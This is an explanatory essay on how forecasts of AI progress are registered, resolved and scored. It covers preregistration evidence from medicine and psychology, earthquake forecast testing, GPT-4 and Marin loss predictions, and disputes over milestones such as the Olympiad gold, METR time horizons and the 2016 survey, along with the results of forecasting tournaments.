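Publishing the number of sealed forecasts, and counting any that stay unopened as misses, keeps a forecaster from revealing only the ones she got right. She can also put all her forecasts in one numbered file, seal it once, and later reveal the whole file. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a study of AI agents that face recurring decisions, lists all its registrations in an appendix, including missed targets and wrong forecasts. Seven are in a public GitHub repository, and GitHub's records confirm their dates. For test tasks drawn at random, the study also records the public random number used in the draw, so readers can check that the tasks weren't chosen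 for being easy. The other registrations were kept on the authors' own machines, so readers have to trust that the list of those is complete.

A forecaster can get around even a complete public list by using several names. Foresight Arena keeps every agent's scores on the blockchain, so a developer can't hide an agent's bad rounds. But anyone with a blockchain address can enter without paying transaction fees, so a developer could enter 50 agents and advertise the one that did best. A registry or custodian that checks identities would make this harder, but it would not help when hundreds of unconnected people publish forecasts and the public remembers the one who was right.

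### Registration in medicine and psychology

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, so researchers could choose the main one after seeing the results. Registration is meant to prevent this form of data snooping.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

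The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome. That is close to the 57% success rate from before 2000.

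However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and the later trials also differed from the earlier ones in ways other than registration. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some of these as explanations. For instance, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments did not face tougher comparisons on that count. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot show that registration caused the fall.

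Some journals offer *registered reports*, in which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers from the same period. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

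This gap is large, but fixing the hypothesis in advance can't explain all of it. A registered report also prevents the journal from rejecting a paper because its result is dull, and researchers may prefer the format for claims they already doubt. Ordinary preregistration, which lacks the journal's promise, showed little difference in a comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar subjects. The average shares of positive results were 69% and 68%. This comparison counted many hypotheses per study, while Scheel and colleagues counted only the first, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. It still suggests that filing a plan may achieve little unless someone enforces it.

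Researchers often depart from their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies with a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans exactly, one disclosed every departure, and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers it examined had kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

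Medicine has the same problem despite its stricter rules. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared trial reports in five leading medical journals with what the researchers had registered or written in their protocols. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the reports on 67 trials left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so. That is more than five of each per trial, counting minor outcomes as well as main ones.

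A dated plan lets readers see that the researchers changed course and ask why, so registration is useful even though some critics dismiss it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* correctly argues that registration neither guarantees sound statistics nor is necessary for them, and that departing from a flawed plan can improve a study. The study of unlogged agent actions is a good example of explaining such a departure. Its author reports dropping a planned split of the data because the dividing line had been drawn after seeing the pilot's misses, and also discloses which details of the runs were visible before the analysis.

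A numerical forecast is easier to check than an analysis plan, since anyone can see whether the number on the note is 31. But findings from medicine suggest that forecasters will still sometimes score themselves on something other than what they registered, and that readers won't notice unless someone compares the two.

### Handing the model to someone else

Earthquake scientists have an independent group compare forecasts with outcomes. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment covered California and its surroundings from 2006 to 2010. The organisers divided the area into about 7,700 cells, and each team stated in advance how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more it expected in each cell. The rules also fixed the official earthquake catalogue and the statistical tests.

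Thirty-one such earthquakes followed. More than half belonged to a single sequence around a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2010, so even though the forecasts were frozen five years ahead, the 31 provided much less evidence than 31 unrelated earthquakes would have.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which grew out of RELM and organised the Italian experiment, extended the idea to forecasts that change from day to day. Modellers give their programs to a testing centre, which runs them on new earthquake records and scores the results. If modellers improve a program, they enter it as a new model with its own starting date.

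This arrangement closes several loopholes because the testing centre knows how many models each team has entered, and the modellers neither choose the data nor score their own forecasts. It also produces more evidence than the engineer's note, which will yield only one forecast error in eighteen months. A frozen program can issue a new forecast every day, using the latest data but following rules that its authors can no longer change. These experiments show that scientists can run such a system for years, but they don't measure how much freezing reduces bias because they have no unfrozen group for comparison.

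An independent centre could do the same for AI by running a frozen trend-fitting program each time someone measures a new system. The best-known frozen forecasts of AI training have had much looser arrangements.

### Forecasting a training run

AI developers try to predict the results of large training runs because the runs are too expensive to repeat. They usually predict the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

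OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example. The company trained smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and fitted a curve to their final losses:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is computing power and $c$ is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. Since $b$ is negative, each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the rest of the loss by the same proportion. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, staff extended the curve to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. They used none of GPT-4's early results, and the prediction was very accurate.

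OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The GPT-4 Technical Report shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group and describes the predictions for the other five as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

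OpenAI calls these HumanEval predictions "registered", but it published them only in March 2023, with the outcome. It named no registry and gave no date that outsiders could check, so they can't tell how many other predictions its staff had made. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) adds that OpenAI's report doesn't explain the prediction method in detail. OpenAI did admit a miss, which is some reassurance. Still, the result is good evidence that OpenAI could predict its own training runs only for readers who already trust its account.

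Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has published more about how it makes its forecasts. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of its smaller models, a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series. That model finished training, unlike Marin's next big run. The forecast relied on runs that used at most a three-hundredth of the model's computing power.

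That next run trained a model with about 535 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, forecast its loss using results from four smaller models and the first 3.84% of the run itself. They committed the forecast on August 25, 2026, at 10:38 UTC, about five hours before the next evaluation. By September 24, there had been 14 more evaluations, all with losses inside the forecast's 90% interval. The forecast's average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own forecast, which used no results from the large run.

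Li and Liu are careful about what they claim to have fixed in advance. Their protocol's date comes from version control, not a registry, and they plan to release the protocol only once a publisher accepts the paper. They settled the scoring rules after the first two outcomes arrived, so only the last 12 outcomes tested both the forecast and the rules. They later revised the forecast but scored the original version.

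Fourteen hits out of 14 is also less impressive than it sounds. Perfectly calibrated intervals would produce this result 23% of the time if the outcomes were independent. The outcomes are far from independent because they are successive points on one fairly smooth curve, so a forecast that gets the first few right will probably get the next few right too.

The most useful test never happened because the run had crashed by September 24, according to its public log. Li and Liu had predicted a final loss of 2.031, with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455. At the last evaluation, only 14.61% of the way through training, the loss was 2.25, already inside that interval. The interval would have been correct even if the model had learned nothing more. It would have failed only if the loss had later risen by more than 0.2 or fallen below 1.85. The central prediction would have been much easier to prove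 wrong.

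## Deciding whether a milestone has been reached

Anyone could check Li and Liu's forecast by reading a number from Marin's public log. Many forecasts of AI progress name a milestone instead, such as "AI will write a publishable mathematics paper", and somebody has to decide whether it has been reached. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, or what value the predicted quantity took.

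In Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, the organiser of a 2026 contest rejects the question "Will Congress do a good job?" A better one asks whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1. An even better one names the newspaper tracker and the update that will settle it. Each version is easier to settle than the last because it leaves less to the judge. But exact wording can miss what the forecaster meant, since Congress could do a good job and stay unpopular.

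Asking what the judges will say doesn't remove the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a correction noted under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report had presented this figure as an ordinary probability that the scenario would happen. But a member who was certain that AI would fall just short of the scenario could still have answered 25%, if they expected a quarter of the panel to misjudge the result.

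### Ten forecasts in plain language

In January 2026, Cotra published ten loosely worded forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, alongside numerical ones such as a forecast of METR's time horizon. For each of five subjects, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored them early, as of August 13, in another post on the blog.

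| Subject | Easier task (80%) | August verdict | Harder task (20%) | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but close | Make a longer film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
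| Designing games | Make a visual novel (a branching story game) as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a text game or visual novel to match a named favourite | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish | "Beaten in spirit" |

The Olympiad milestone was the easiest to judge, because the contest supplied the problems, the date and the marking scheme. The wedding was nearly as easy. Cotra reasoned that companies would profit from an AI wedding planner and that she would have heard of the first success. That argument is weaker for a birthday party, which a family could organise with AI without telling anyone. Cotra had delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's answer was that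 someone had probably organised a party this way without reporting it, and Sol's was that this probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but settled on "unclear", since an agent might manage a party if someone spent more on it than the party was worth.

In her January post, she had instead said she would rely on friends who understood current AI well to judge tasks that high costs made hard to test. She can still do that in December, but nobody could have predicted the August verdicts from the January rules alone.

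The forecast's wording also changed slightly. In January, Cotra compared the AI with a top player of Slay the Spire 2. The version quoted in August compared it with a top player who had 50 hours of practice, which is an easier standard to meet. The change didn't affect the outcome, because the best-documented agents had won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of the 21 games played two levels higher. They did this with software written specially for the game, which the forecast didn't allow.

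*LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, is much more exact about the same game. It requires three consecutive wins at the lowest difficulty, without replaying from saved games or using a solver during play. But an agent that wins 60% of its games will win three in a row after about nine games on average, so a developer who kept trying could pass without a reliable agent. The question's creator later added that the agent should have a better than 75% chance of a winning streak, and also had to say what would happen if the game's makers added another boss.

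The visual novel shows how a quick check can be too lenient. Both AI models cited games on sale whose makers advertise them as almost entirely AI-generated. Cotra suspects that most needed more human work than the single paragraph of instructions her forecast allowed, though she thinks a good agent could now meet the strict version. In July, a researcher at METR (2026) re-examined AI work related to Slay the Spire that they had scored months earlier, and found moderate problems that were not obvious the first time. In the researcher's experience, AI work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection, more so than human work.

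### A paper "beaten in spirit"

Cotra's forecast about the paper is the hardest to settle. By August, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra said the milestone had clearly been reached. Several people replied that AI agents could not yet explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. She then called the forecast ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit", because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

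The objectors' reading fits the text better. The January forecast was that AI would not "write a paper" from scratch, and writing is part of that. Cotra's intended meaning is not on the record, so an outsider could not have used it to decide whether the milestone had been reached. But the paper only had to be good enough that it "could get published", so an editor's decision would not settle the matter either.

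A stricter forecaster could have required an acceptance letter. But a journal might take longer than a year to review a paper, or refuse an AI author whatever the quality of the work. The venues named in a forecast also matter. The annual State of AI Report had predicted that a major machine-learning "conference or workshop" would accept an AI-generated paper. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* counts this as correct because a workshop accepted one, which would not have been enough if the prediction had said only "conference".

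Cotra's verdict on the paper did not favor her own forecast, since she had given it only a 20% chance. If August 13 had been the deadline, her Brier score (lower is better) would depend on how the three disputed milestones were judged. Each forecast on the right side of 50% scores 0.04, and each on the wrong side scores 0.64. The other seven verdicts are fairly clear, and she is right on six of them. If the party and the visual novel count as done and the paper doesn't, her average is 0.10. If all three go the other way, it is 0.28, worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time.

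### The 2016 survey

A larger set of old forecasts shows the same thing. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when each of 32 narrow tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. An analyst who scored the answers in February 2023 judged that AI had managed 10 of the tasks. The researchers had expected about nine, and their Brier score was 0.21.

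Other people who checked the list disagreed with some verdicts. The effect of a disagreement depends on the forecast. If a scorer changes an outcome from "no" to "yes", a forecast with probability $p$ goes from scoring $p^2$ to scoring $(1-p)^2$, so the average over $N$ forecasts changes by

$$\frac{(1-p)^2 - p^2}{N} = \frac{1-2p}{N}$$

The analyst had rounded every forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, with 10% as the minimum, so we can recompute the score with each disputed verdict reversed. Reversing a verdict does not change the score when $p = 0.5$.

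| Task | Chance given | Verdict | What the scorers disputed | Score if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort very large lists | 50% | Done | Whether the method had to be a particular kind of neural network | 0.21 |
| Write good Python code | 10% | Done | Whether examples in the training data broke the rules | 0.19 |
| Transcribe speech | 10% | Done | Whether AI coped with accents and noise as well as a typical person | 0.19 |
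| Beat the best StarCraft players | 50% | Not done | Whether "best" meant professionals or the champion | 0.21 |
| Translate like a bilingual person | 10% | Not done | How good a bilingual amateur is | 0.24 |
| Get high marks for a school essay | 10% | Not done | Whether a chatbot released just after the cut-off counted | 0.24 |

The Python dispute was over the word "given". Under the survey's criteria, the system would be "given" only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. One reviewer objected that language models had already seen sorting programs in their training data. The analyst took "given" to mean what the system receives after training. Both readings are reasonable, and the researchers who answered in 2016 had little reason to think about the difference, because nobody was yet writing software with models trained on most of the world's public code.

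One critic of the transcription verdict withdrew his objection after finding that he had misremembered the standard. He thought AI had to match the best human transcribers, but the survey's standard was a typical human in a noisy place. Another person tried OpenAI's Whisper on a noisy recording and thought it did worse than a typical human. Reversing both the Python and transcription verdicts would improve the researchers' score to 0.16.

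The analyst also changed two verdicts after publication, on StarCraft and on whether AI could explain its play in a game, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole increase came from the second verdict, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which scores the same either way. The strictest reading of every disputed task, including explaining a game, gives a score of 0.14, and the most generous gives 0.26. Readings more generous to AI worsen the researchers' score because they had thought most of these tasks unlikely so soon.

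The comparison between forecasts depends less than the score does on how milestones are judged. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if the dates had been 1.5 times closer. Counting the school essay as done raises their score to 0.24 and puts both alternatives at 0.29, so their actual dates still have the best (lowest) score.

The survey asked what would be *feasible*, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, but the analyst could only count what somebody had publicly done. No decision about how to interpret a milestone's wording can fix this mismatch. The researchers gave AI an even chance of beating people at the video game Angry Birds within four years and a 90% chance within six. By 2023 it had not done so, perhaps only because no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

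### What counts as an Olympiad gold

Forecasts that all said "gold medal" were resolved differently for the same International Mathematical Olympiad, even though the contest looks much easier to judge. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, and the organisers award gold above a mark that changes from year to year.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a disagreement between the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected faster progress. Christiano gave an 8% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. He would have liked to pick that problem after seeing the exam, but he committed to using problem 6, except in certain cases where problem 3 was likely to be harder.

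Commenters criticised both definitions. A fixed procedure might select an inequality that is hard for people but that a computer can solve by routine calculation. Luck could also affect whether a program won gold. One commenter, who had helped to run a similar contest, argued that specialised programs might have solved five of the six problems in 2015, enough for 35 points, without being close to solving the sixth.

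The definitions gave different results in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five problems and failed problem 6. Each scored 35 points, just enough for gold. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano's 8% forecast for gold therefore failed badly, while his 4% forecast for solving the hardest problem succeeded, although both were meant to describe the same ability.

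Forecasters also disagreed about which AI systems could qualify. Manifold's loosely worded question *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved to yes. But Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved to no, because OpenAI and Google had used unreleased models and no public model came close in an independent test. The second question's creator promised to pay the losers double if someone later found a prompting method that got those older public models to gold on the 2025 problems and worked nearly as well on the 2026 ones.

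Polymarket, where people bet real money, would accept only a win shown by the IMO Grand Challenge or the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize. A trading record for its question, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, shows "yes" shares selling for a tenth of a cent. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge committee, along with the trading firm XTX Markets. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the contest, which OpenAI and Google had not done. Yudkowsky had complained about this condition years earlier, because a developer could have the ability and still fail the test.

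The Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had the same restriction. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* copied most of the Metaculus criteria, dropped the open-source condition, and named someone to settle disputes.

Christiano and Yudkowsky's own disagreement took longer to settle. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve to yes once either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Months before the 2025 contest, traders were arguing about whether a new model could qualify on the 2024 problems. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, which might allow this. Christiano replied that the AI had to exist before the contest. He explained on Manifold that this condition meant nobody had to judge whether a model had learned from the published answers. The market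 closed on December 9, almost five months after the medals.

### Private results, budgets and self-reported scores

AI forecasters have to consider whether a milestone has been reached privately, because developers withhold their strongest models from the public. Outsiders can sometimes check the output without access to the system. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes in his newsletter how a company used a non-public Anthropic model to find a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. A computer checked every step, so the proof is secure. But outsiders can't rerun the system to see how much help it needed, so judging a forecast that AI would find such a proof "without human help" would depend on the company's account.

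Developers often mark their own work as well. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it tested its model under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. The evidence was stronger for the first perfect AI score, which Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), explains that companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to send their answers to the Olympiad's organisers for marking within a set time. It also mentions an investor's claim on LinkedIn that four other AI systems had scored 42 out of 42. All these results suggest that AI systems can do well at the Olympiad, but a question that required official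 marking could count only the results marked by the organisers.

Small choices by developers can matter when a score is near a threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic reimplemented 39 of one benchmark's 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. The score would be 80% if the missing task counted as a failure.

A score also depends on money and on *scaffolding*, the software that developers build around a model to give it tools and manage its attempts. Google DeepMind's 2024 system reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad, but Willison points out that people first translated the problems into formal language and that the system took up to three days to solve some of them. Developers can also raise scores by running many attempts and using the marking program to pick the best. A system that solves a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

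The AI Digest survey, an annual forecasting exercise, deals with this carefully in its 2026 question about METR's doubling time, which Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* reproduces. The survey bans using the marking program to choose the best attempt, since people can't do that, and limits the AI's spending to what people would cost. Suppose a test has four tasks for which people would cost $100, $200, $400 and $3,000, and the AI solves any three. The organisers add the three lowest costs to get $700, then allow another $400 for the failed task, the highest of those three costs, so the AI may spend $1,100 in total. This rule prevents a developer from justifying a huge budget by pointing to the one expensive task that the system failed.

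### What happens when the test is replaced

The same question has a fallback clause. If METR releases "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length", the organisers will use the new suite. This is better than having no such clause. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* counts the longest horizon that METR measures, without naming a version of the suite, so traders could argue about whether November's 27 hours on new tasks is comparable to January's five.

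But the clause leaves much to the judge's discretion. METR's January suite had changed some systems' horizons by more than half, and nobody had said in advance how large a difference would still be "comparable". The clause also doesn't say what to do if a new suite fails the test, or how to treat systems that METR measured only on the old one. The treatment of those systems matters because the answer comes from a line fitted to a year of record-setting systems. If the judge combines February's best horizon on one suite with November's on the other, the doubling time is nearly eight months, compared with 3.6 months on the new tasks alone. These results fall under different answers in the market, "more than 7 months" and "3.5–4 months".

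The survey names the forecaster Eli Lifland as its judge and lets him decide whether to include systems that METR tests after the end of the year. Lifland also judged the previous survey and stayed anonymous on its leaderboard for that reason, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Anonymity keeps him from advertising a good rank, but a judge who made no forecast would be better.

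### A month-long task by 2028

Two people could disagree about nearly every word of the claim "AI will do month-long software tasks by 2028". A working month is about 167 hours, but how long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same repairs, so a month's work for a newcomer might take a maintainer between 9 and 33 hours. The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon on one class of easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. At that ratio, a system with a METR horizon of just over eight hours could already do month-long tasks of that class, and METR had measured a longer horizon by February 2026.

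A version that the strangers could settle might look like this:

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least one AI system has a 50% time horizon of 167 hours or more |
| Dates | METR has access to the system by December 31, 2027, and publishes its estimate by June 30, 2028 |
| Measure and version | METR's central estimate on the tasks with checkable answers that it reported on in November 2026, with lengths based on skilled newcomers |
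| Budget | Each attempt may cost up to what a person would earn for the task at $100 an hour, and produces one submission |
| Evidence | METR must run the test. The system may be private, but a developer's own score does not count |
| Judge | Two named people with no forecast or money at stake, and a named third if they disagree |
| If METR replaces the tasks | Use the new ones if METR has measured at least five systems with horizons above five hours on both sets, and the median ratio of new to old horizons is between 0.67 and 1.5 |
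| If the tasks become too easy | Resolve to yes if METR's published lower bound is at least 167 hours, even if it gives no central estimate |
| If neither rule settles it | The judges decide by December 31, 2028, from public evidence, whether a system would have met the original claim |

The budget allows $16,700 for a 167-hour task. The limit of 1.5 on the ratio is a judgement call. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 1.5 is about two months of progress, which seems tolerable for a forecast made a year ahead.

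METR staff, asked informally about their own measure, put the chance of having a comparable figure to report for the end of 2026 at only around 60%. Annulling the question whenever METR can't give a number would be simpler, but it would bias the scores, because a very capable system is harder to measure than a weak one. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 40% chance, and 40 are reached. If METR can't measure half of the milestones that were reached but can measure all those that were missed, the organisers annul 20 questions, and only 20 of the remaining 80 count as reached. Forecasters who honestly answered 40% will look overconfident, and they would have scored better by answering 25%.

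We can test the wording on some awkward cases. If a developer announces a horizon of 200 hours from its own tests, the answer is no until METR repeats them. If METR estimates 180 hours, the answer is yes, even if the interval runs from 60 to 900. If a company privately replaces its programmers with AI for months at a time but never gives METR access, the answer is no, although the original claim was plainly meant to cover such a case.

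A forecaster who cares about that last case can publish a second, looser question beside the exact one, such as "Will AI do most of the month-long jobs that software companies now give to one programmer?" The looser question needs a named judge, who should explain the verdict in writing. The forecaster should give a separate probability for each question, so that nobody can pick the more flattering question in 2028.

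## Forecasting tournaments and surveys on AI, and how much their scores prove

Since 2021, several organisations have asked groups of people to forecast AI progress, recorded their answers with a date, and scored them once the deadlines passed. Most of the questions concern benchmark scores, which are easier to settle than whether an AI could carry out a practical task. It is harder to tell what a good or bad result shows about the forecasters.

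### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, opened a prize contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants had until the end of September to predict the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each score. The table shows the first year's results, which Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*.

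| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. AI passed 50% three years early.

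The size of the MATH error depended heavily on the deadline. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a language model given extra training on mathematics, and its developers published it on June 30, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high instead of 38 points too low.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had not used the full width allowed on MATH, and he thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. The June 2022 score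 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher.

Width matters because a good scoring rule for numerical forecasts rewards people for admitting uncertainty. One standard rule, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up a squared error at every possible threshold:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2 dx$$

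Here $y$ is the result, $F(x)$ is the forecaster's probability that the result will be $x$ or less, and the bracketed term is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who was certain of 12.7% on MATH would score 37.6, the size of the miss in percentage points. One who thought 12.7% and 50.3% equally likely would score 9.4.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had and that Hypermind's forecasters had done worst. Hypermind's median for MMLU had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. He cautioned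 that his own success rested on two questions.

GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU, and its developers knew the score long before the public did. A participant in the Hypermind contest commented that they had not forecast on the MMLU question because they had learned the result months early, and only their own honesty had kept them from doing so. The date on a frozen forecast shows that it was made before the result was public, but not that the forecaster didn't know the result.

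### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on risks such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other when they disagreed.

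By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
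| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The percentage for a benchmark is presumably the chance that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. Well-calibrated forecasters predict too low about as often as too high, so their percentages would average about 50%, not 100%, even though all four things happened. By that standard, the experts were somewhat too cautious and the superforecasters much too cautious.

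The experts' advantage on AI may reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress as much as any special knowledge. In climate technology, both experts and superforecasters expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to be capturing 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 320,000. The actual figure was 10,000. The climate experts were not the same people as the AI experts, but both sets of experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did.

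Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat either of two baseline forecasts, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the "no change" forecast, and none that it beat the trend forecast.

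The baselines did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The "no change" baseline must have done badly on MATH and MMLU, where scores rose a lot. A tournament's overall result against a baseline therefore depends on its mix of questions, and this result doesn't show that assuming no change was a good way to forecast AI in 2022.

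### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The largest scored set of one-year AI forecasts comes from a survey by the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and drew 421 respondents. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

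| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting level in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
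| Share of Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |
| OpenAI reports at least medium cybersecurity risk | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI reports at least medium risk from autonomous models | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI reports high risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI reports high risk from persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | Annulled |

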